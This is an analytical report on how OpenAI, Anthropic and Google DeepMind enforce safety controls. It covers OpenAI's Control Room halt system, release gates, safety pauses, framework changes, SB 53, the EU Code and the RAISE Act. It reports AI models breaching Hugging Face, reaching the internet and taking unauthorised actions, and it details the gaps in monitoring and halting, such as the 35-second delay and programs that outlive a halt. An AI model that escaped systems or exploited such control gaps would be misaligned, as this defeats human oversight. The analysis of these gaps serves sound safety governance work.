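凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. The monitoring system sends it the identity of the job that has to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored temporarily in a cache, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

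The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into their own program. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses requests until Control Room is working again. This protection covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research.

Failing closed removes the most obvious bypass, turning the control off. An administrator acting alone might still be able to exempt a job or restore its permission, and OpenAI's published descriptions don't rule this out. Control Room therefore counts as enforced with a bypass, though it comes closer to the top grade than most controls here.

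The 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to stop the job. A faster stop would have helped a lot in September if people had decided early and then struggled to shut the job down, but it would have made little difference if the delay came from deciding what to do. The timeline in 日本時事新聞 doesn't distinguish between these two causes of the delay.

OpenAI has also addressed part of the decision problem. Its monitors can now pause some jobs themselves, depending on the risk. If they detect that a research model has reached the internet, they page the security team and stop the work automatically. This improves on the August arrangement, at least for the breaches the monitors recognise. It is still weaker than blocking the connection, because the model may already have sent something out by the time the work stops.

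If each agent takes one action every five seconds, 10,000 agents can take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds before they stop. Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily halt a program the model has already started, so Control Room still needs a working sandbox.

| Control | Grade | Reported coverage or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's escape classifier | Enforced with a bypass | Internal evaluations, and some training environments |
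| Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring | Detected | "Most" other internal agent use |
| Anthropic's practices for outside testers | Procedural | Cyber tests of pre-release models with reduced safeguards |
| OpenAI's isolated research environments | Enforced with a bypass | Frontier model training |
| OpenAI's urgent alerts, as of August | Detected | Tool use in training and evaluations from Sol upwards, and all tool use by Astra |
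| OpenAI's 30-minute pause, as of August | Procedural | Same as the alerts |
| OpenAI's Control Room | Enforced with a bypass | Research jobs, after a decision to stop |

The evidence level for all of these is "reported".

### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates all of these changes. It requires safeguards for some internal use, but the measures it lists are only examples, so it doesn't bind the company to 30-minute responses, to Control Room, or to spending 20% extra on monitoring. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internally deployed models only in some cases, where it addresses the risk that they get around human oversight.

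In guidelines published on 28 September, OpenAI goes further in one respect, arguing that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about the risk, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of ability brings complications that are hard to anticipate. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour.

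"Should be required" is an opinion about what the rule ought to be, so for now this is an intention. A definite promise to write the document before each run would be procedural, and software that blocked a run from continuing without the document could raise the grade further.

Anthropic likewise presents its new classifier and tester practices as changes it has made, without tying them to a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has promised to say more about its defences in its next risk report. Google DeepMind's framework mentions sandboxes for untrusted inputs, but as an example of how to protect model weights.

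OpenAI has promised to rewrite its safety framework, which could turn its new practices into commitments. Axios reported in August that the company saw its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none is a new framework. The GPT-6.2 system card, from November, still uses the old one. Until the new framework appears, OpenAI could relax most of these controls without breaking a published commitment, as long as it still judged its safeguards sufficient.

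## Testing models and deciding whether to release or pause

OpenAI can halt a research job within 35 seconds of deciding to, but the decision can take much longer. People also make the bigger decisions, such as whether a model needs stronger safeguards and whether to release it. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a chain of people test the model, write up the risks, give advice and decide, and sometimes someone else can overrule them.

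### From the test to the decision

OpenAI documents its process in the most detail. Before a deployment, staff run automated tests to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. They test a version that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available tools. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a way to get more from the model.

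Staff put the scores in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group reads the Safeguards Report and recommends release, more testing or different conditions. The chief executive or a delegate then decides.

The group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions as needed. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, but neither the board nor its safety committee has to review decisions before launch.

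OpenAI's framework is less clear about who runs the tests. The 2023 beta version gave research, evaluations and forecasting to a Preparedness team, which was expected to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The current version mentions only "our team". According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists. Disbanding it would not break the current framework, which doesn't promise that a particular team will do the work.

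Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn staff that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. For each later version, staff first judge whether the model has changed enough to need another assessment. If a model reaches a critical level, staff also prepare a safety case, and the release has to wait until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

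Google doesn't name that function. It can also waive the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. Before further development, Google requires only adequate security, not the safeguards it requires for a release.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report that covers all of the company's deployed models, so their approval isn't necessarily a decision about any one release. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These powers make it harder for the company to choose a friendly reviewer, but they don't let the Trust veto releases.

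| Link | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Own teams (procedural) | Own staff, plus outsiders if OpenAI sees a need (procedural) | Own staff, with an exemption for low-risk releases (procedural) |
| Safety argument | Risk report (procedural) | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports (procedural) | Risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels (procedural) |
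| Advice | Outside reviewers, if the Trust asks (power only) | Safety Advisory Group, though leaders can act without it (procedural) | Unspecified internal reviews (intention) |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report (procedural) | Chief executive or delegate (procedural) | Unnamed "governance function" (procedural) |
| Overruling | Board, normally told afterwards (power only) | Board (power only) | "Escalation procedures" (intention) |

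"Power only" means a body may act but hasn't promised to, so there is no commitment to grade. OpenAI's automated tests come closest to a higher grade, because a score above a preset level works like an alarm. But someone has to run the tests and report the scores, so the tests are still procedural.

None of the three frameworks describes a mechanism that would stop a release lacking approval. The closest is the change management process that the security appendix to OpenAI's framework requires for models rated High. Staff must authorise, document, test and approve every change to systems, applications and infrastructure before deploying it. Adding a new model to the public product is presumably such a change. But OpenAI doesn't connect this approval to the Safety Advisory Group or the Safeguards Report, so an engineering manager might be able to give it. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether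 software enforces the process.

Outsiders can't tell whether the companies have release gates they haven't described. They may, since many software teams can't put new code into a product until a colleague approves it in the deployment system.

### A release that needs two signatures

A company could build a release gate from ordinary security tools. The following hypothetical design uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check.

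1. Staff compute the fingerprint of the finished model file. Changing a single weight would produce a different fingerprint.
2. They write a release record containing that fingerprint, a second fingerprint for the settings (including which classifiers must run), the service the release is for, and an expiry date.
3. Two named officers each sign the record with a key stored on a hardware device that never reveals it.
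4. Before loading the model, each server computes both fingerprints again. It refuses to load the model unless they match the record, the record is for that service and hasn't expired, and two different officers have signed it.

The check takes little time. At one gigabyte per second, a server would need about 17 minutes to fingerprint a one-terabyte model, or about ten seconds if it split the file into 1,000 pieces and processed 100 at a time.

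Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce rules like "No server loads an unsigned model", because the server can refuse before the breach happens. This rule stops both a hurried manager who skips the approval and an engineer who picks the wrong file. If staff train the model further after the officers sign, the fingerprint changes and they need new signatures. The expiry date forces a new decision every few months, if servers also check it while the model is running.

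Including the settings in the signed record matters as much as including the weights. A single setting turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on its feedback platforms for eleven months, and a signature on the weights alone wouldn't have changed that. If the record had included the settings, the officers would have had to sign a document that contained the exemption, though they could easily have missed it.

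The gate counts as enforced only if no single person can get around it. An administrator who can add a key to the list of officers, or install server software without the check, can release any model, so changing the list or the software would also need two people. Cloud partners' servers, research clusters and the site where a company publishes open weights would all need the same check.

The gate can't verify the officers' judgment. One officer might sign whatever the other has signed, or both might sign in good faith because a poor test missed a dangerous ability. The company could also require the testing system to sign its results, which would prove that a test took place and that nobody altered the scores afterwards, but not that the test was good.

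OpenAI would face an additional difficulty because a two-signature gate gives the second officer a veto, while the company's framework gives the final decision to one person and denies its advisory group a veto. OpenAI would have to change its rules or treat the second signature as a formality. Even a real veto may not last long if the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to sign, though the replacement would leave a record.

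Parts of this design already exist. Anthropic's approval system for access to weights and OpenAI's Control Room both block unauthorized requests. In 2024, Anthropic also planned to require records of where software packages came from. A release gate would apply similar checks to the public product, so cost and difficulty are weak reasons to go without one.

### Late tests and a missed review

The frameworks have a short and mixed record. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left out basic elicitation techniques. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy with others it thought better, without first amending the policy's ambiguous wording. Finally, it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

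The missing elicitation techniques were probably the most serious of these. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A tester who tries once per task will report a success rate of about 20%, but an attacker who can try ten times and recognise a success will get at least one about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. A company could therefore judge a model to be safely below a threshold that the model had already crossed for anyone willing to retry.

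Anthropic judged that none of the four lapses had created more than minimal risk. It argued that finishing the evaluation three days late had allowed staff to improve the tests, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This is a reasonable argument for flexible deadlines, since a mechanism that enforced the old deadline might have led staff to finish on time with worse tests. But Anthropic was assessing its own lapse and relaxing the deadline it had missed. The public knows about the lapses only because the company disclosed them.

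In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it. The test happened before any developer had published a frontier safety framework, so it is weak evidence about current practice. But it does illustrate the coverage problem, because a release gate on OpenAI's servers would not have stopped a test on Microsoft's servers.

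### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons, which it had never done before, according to Fortune (2026). The pauses overlapped, and OpenAI gave more than one reason for them.

After its models breached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. From 7 August it also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and a significant number of these jobs were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

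On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. On that test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

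The case for the safeguards is harder to assess. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and that classifiers and monitoring provided further protection. Under OpenAI's framework, staff must set a minimum performance level for each safeguard, but the announcement doesn't give one for refusals. It also doesn't include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

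News reports suggested that the framework required the pauses. Fortune wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as required by the framework.

The text is weaker than these summaries suggest. For a Critical model, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The halt can therefore end once OpenAI has written down what safeguards it needs, which might not take long. A separate rule does require sufficient safeguards during development, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient. The published framework lists controls for High models but not for Critical ones.

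On 7 August, OpenAI also hadn't yet rated Astra Critical; it had only concluded that it couldn't rule this out. On a strict reading, the duty to halt began with the rating, and by then the new safeguards were in place. On a more cautious reading, the duty began on 7 August, and OpenAI did less than "halt further development" suggests, because it continued Astra work that met the new requirements. Either way, the framework gave OpenAI a reason to slow down but left it almost entirely to the company to decide how much and for how long.

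The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was more clearly voluntary. It extended beyond Astra, and the framework doesn't require a pause after a security incident. The same is true of OpenAI's decision to stop training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, after an agent got online on 20 September.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so when Astra reached that level. OpenAI didn't break a commitment, because it had only stated an expectation, but it had to handle its first Critical model under rules it had considered unfinished.

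### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also paused some work that summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company suspended outside cyber tests, briefly stopped its in-house tests of pre-release models, and for several weeks stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on those models. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September.

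On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer delay, but news reports differed on what the company was delaying. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned both.

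*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Amodei (2026), announces that between November and January Anthropic put off "the pretraining of our next model" for six weeks or more. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the relevant paragraph in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Delaying it will probably push back the next model's release, but the quoted paragraph doesn't announce a separate pause on releases.

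Amodei says the delay is mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and denies that an incident prompted it. Nolan says Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic chose this pause. Its policy requires a delay in only two situations, one of which is a clear lead with a highly capable model. Amodei doesn't claim that either applies, and calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral". He also notes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that he doesn't see a clear lead. Someone else might see one, but Anthropic decides whether its lead is clear. In April 2026, just over five weeks after dropping its broader commitment to pause unilaterally, the company had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

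| Pause | Length | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Chosen |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Partly required, with the length left to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, with different end dates | Partly required, with the extent left to OpenAI |
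| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Chosen |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Chosen |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Chosen |

All of these pauses are described as "reported" because a training run that doesn't happen leaves little for outsiders to see, and they can't easily tell how much of a delay a company would have needed anyway for engineering reasons.

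### Should people keep these decisions?

The pauses are the best argument for leaving such decisions to people, because most of them fell outside any written rule, and an automated control can only apply written rules. A control that let work proceed whenever a model scored below its danger threshold would have allowed Anthropic's pretraining to start in November as planned.

People can also notice when a test is misleading. OpenAI's staff didn't trust Astra's perfect score until they had checked it with fresh problems. The second test confirmed the first, but an automated gate based on the public score would have acted the same way even if the model had seen the answers. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. A fixed rule wouldn't remove that subjectivity, since someone would have to choose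 the score that triggers it.

However, a company that is free to pause can also decide not to, or to resume early. The people deciding also have a large stake in the decision. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. That is encouraging, but investors might react very differently if a company was losing customers to a faster rival.

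*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written after an earlier essay by Amodei, objects to company heads making these decisions. Even granting that Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. This objection supports giving the decisions to other people, such as regulators, rather than to software. Amodei partly agrees. Ortutay reports that he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

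One of Amodei's proposals is unusually well suited to technical enforcement. He suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. People would have to judge whether a model is "significantly more powerful", but software could then refuse requests from research jobs until the 14 days were up. Without evidence that Anthropic's systems will do this, the waiting period counts as procedural.

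## Changing, waiving and breaking the commitments, and what the law adds

Developers can rewrite any commitment in their own frameworks, so a grade applies only to one version of the text. Anthropic, for example, could drop its 14-day waiting period tomorrow. If a rewrite removes the requirement to run a classifier, the classifier keeps running until someone removes it, but the company can now do so without breaking a commitment.

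### Who can change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to log what changed and to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. In the log, Anthropic explained that it had left sophisticated insiders out of its 2025 security standard because so few employees could steal a model.

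Anthropic amended version 3 four times in its first 134 days. Frequent changes aren't necessarily bad; one of these gave the Trust its power to request outside reviews.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. This goes through the same process as a recommendation about a release, so the chief executive or a delegate can decide. Several executives and the advisory group can propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which may not mean approval.

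| Document | Who decides on changes | When the public finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Board, after consulting the Trust | By the day the change takes effect |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or delegate | No set notice |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Legal department oversees, two boards informed | Up to 30 days afterwards |

For up to a month, an outsider could be assessing a version of the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI has already replaced. Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times in about two years, and California's disclosure law gives it the same 30 days to publish changes to whichever document it uses to comply.

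Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is easier to change than its policy. The company says it will "strive" not to lower goals merely because it can't reach them, and it removes goals once it has met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It met the goal in October, almost three months early, and took it off the Roadmap. This is good progress, but the Roadmap no longer gives Anthropic a reason to keep the new system for finding jailbreaks running.

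A less noticeable clause in the policy partly makes up for this. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later risk report. Under this procedural duty, Anthropic can still drop a control it has reported, but it has to tell people, possibly several months later.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

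OpenAI can also lower its requirements without rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The framework's "Marginal risk" clause allows this after a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker safeguards. The rationale is that one company does little good by withholding a dangerous ability that people can already get elsewhere. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but that requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

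Anthropic can also argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. These safeguards are procedural, but they take the final decision away from the chief executive, who keeps it under OpenAI's clause.

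OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, unlike its older Preparedness Framework, has no exception based on what rivals do. If OpenAI used the Preparedness Framework's exception, the newer document would still require it to keep the remaining risk within "acceptable levels". But OpenAI judges what is acceptable, so this requirement may not constrain it much.

Anthropic's other commitments about competitors are meant to raise its standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. The two commitments that require a delay depend on evidence about competitors that is hard to get. One applies only if there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models can show they are safe, so a single competitor that cannot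 show this would release Anthropic from it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back any model that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy. In its announcement, Anthropic blamed a combination of ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the possibility that one company might be unable to build future safeguards alone.

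Anthropic's example of ambiguous evidence was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. On safeguards, the company cited RAND's view that nobody could yet reach the highest of RAND's security levels. Anthropic could have kept the old policy and defined the later safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

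Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sees the rewrite as evidence that companies don't keep voluntary promises when they become expensive. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The article quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies when they became inconvenient.

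Karnofsky's point raises a serious problem for strict commitments in general. If a company must stop when a model crosses a threshold, and its own staff decide whether the model has crossed it, a harsher consequence gives them more reason to decide that it hasn't, which can make their judgment less reliable.

However, Anthropic's own account also contains the best argument for the old approach. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, because it needed them to meet the standard. In this case, a procedural promise led to a technical control. Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will create similar pressure, but it doesn't have to hold back a model if it misses a Roadmap goal.

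GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the Roadmap and risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI is probably right that it is better to be honest about the constraints. But Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause before reaching the levels where it expected to struggle, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but the policy doesn't promise this.

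### How staff can report a breach

Outsiders rarely see a broken procedure, so employees are often the only people who can report one. Anthropic's staff can choose who receives their report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't work for that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update, which includes complaints that turned out to be unfounded, and is told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

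Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, it published an update to its reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful because much of the framework depends on judgement, so many employees will be unsure.

According to AIWI's published summary of the policy, the channel covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy but not other misconduct or violations of law, which Anthropic handles under separate policies. Employees can report anonymously through an outside tool, and research partners and testing organisations can apparently use the channel too.

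OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees report possible violations through the company's general policy on raising concerns, and commits the company to investigating those reports. People outside Anthropic can report jailbreaks and security flaws by email, through a web form or through its bug-bounty programmes, according to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*. Anthropic learned from an outsider that contractors had been misusing its models.

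All of these channels are procedural, and they help only if someone notices the breach. Nobody inside Anthropic reported the missing biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months, presumably because nobody knew they were missing.

### What California requires

A law that attaches consequences to a procedural commitment gives the company a stronger reason to keep it but doesn't add a technical control to enforce it. If someone forgets the procedure, the release still goes ahead, and any penalty comes later.

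California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to a list of subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and models that evade oversight inside the company.

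The statute lists the topics a framework must discuss but names no technical control, and it leaves the developer to choose the thresholds and safeguards. The developer can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Once the framework is public, though, failing to follow it is a violation, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each one.

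Gallagher considers this fine far too small to deter anyone, and cites a reported revenue rate for Anthropic of nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A lawsuit could also reveal internal documents and worry customers, but the fine itself is very small compared with the value of releasing a model on time.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. This gives some legal weight to controls that a company merely reports, because inventing one would be legally risky. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably cover an honest mistake like Anthropic's "very low" risk rating from before it discovered the missing classifiers.

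Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI had to report it under this law.

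The Act's whistleblower protections may do more for enforcement than its penalties, because a prosecutor is unlikely to notice that a company skipped an internal review unless someone inside reports it. Large developers must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates on any resulting investigation. Developers also cannot stop these employees from going to the attorney general with reasonable evidence of a violation.

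### The European Code and New York's law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. A developer can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how it complies, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

The Code's safety and security chapter comes much closer than SB 53 to specifying technical controls. Signatories must first state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. An appendix then lists measures for protecting unreleased weights:

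- encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys kept in secure hardware
- alerts if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- multi-factor authentication for access to weights
- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces that can reach the weights

Encryption and multi-factor authentication could block an attacker if a company built them well. The alerts and rate limits would fall under "detected". The appendix also contains procedural measures, such as background checks and outside security reviews. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This seems a sensible compromise, because a list of controls can go out of date, but it also means an outsider who finds a control missing hasn't necessarily found a breach.

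Signatories to the Code must give the EU's AI Office their full framework and any updates within five business days of confirming them. A company that cut its framework back too far could breach the Code even if it followed the new version fully. SB 53 specifies much less about how good a framework must be.

New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's SB 53. In June 2025 the legislature passed a stronger bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also included the critical failure of "technical or administrative controls" among the incidents developers might have to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text closer to SB 53.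 The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Time to report an incident | Highest penalty | Names technical controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million per violation | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the Code, with substitutes allowed |
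| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

The AI Act gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million.

Whether laws should name controls at all is disputed. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of prescription as arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher largely accepts this but doesn't want companies to write the standards either, and points to financial accounting, where an expert non-profit body sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. AI has no equivalent. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

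### Which document the law enforces

California's SB 53 makes a developer follow its framework, but the developer chooses which document counts as the framework. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to serve as its framework under that law and as the public summary of a fuller document under the EU Code. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland in the EU.

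The legal origins are easy to see in the text. Its definition of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, is close to California's and covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. Its security measures, including encryption and rate limits, are listed under headings that closely match those in the EU Code's appendix. This may explain why OpenAI names more mechanisms there than in most of its other commitments.

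The wording is vaguer elsewhere. OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from outside experts, and it calls its tiers for harmful manipulation and most loss-of-control risks exploratory. The Preparedness Framework requires the Safeguards Report. OpenAI refers readers to that framework for details of how it governs releases, but that reference probably doesn't make every promise in the framework enforceable in California.

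Anthropic has made a similar split. Its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks", and the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes that framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards tied to them. The split is understandable, because a company will make fewer ambitious promises if each one can lead to a lawsuit, and a separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher. But it also means Anthropic could break a promise in its better-known policy without necessarily breaking the law.

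### Alleged breaches

Gallagher alleges that three other developers have broken or evaded their own frameworks. The clearest case is Elon Musk's company xAI. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Software could easily have enforced the limit, because it was a single number. The case shows that even a precise promise achieves little if people can decide at the last minute that it doesn't apply. The release came before SB 53 took effect.

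The case against OpenAI depends on how one sentence in its Preparedness Framework is read. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. That rating triggers the framework's safeguards against a model pursuing harmful aims. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the text unambiguous. The Midas Project alleged that the release also broke SB 53, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

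Also in February, Google released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations for any update that materially improved performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. If so, Google may have kept its promise to test the model, but the results weren't available to users when they started using it.

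These are a campaign group's allegations, not legal findings, and Gallagher reports no penalty for any of them. The companies' main defences were that a rule didn't apply or that they had already satisfied it. No independent body could settle either point before the models reached the public.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page text, under which companies should have four layers of control. They should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls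 work, an external auditor should assess them independently, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

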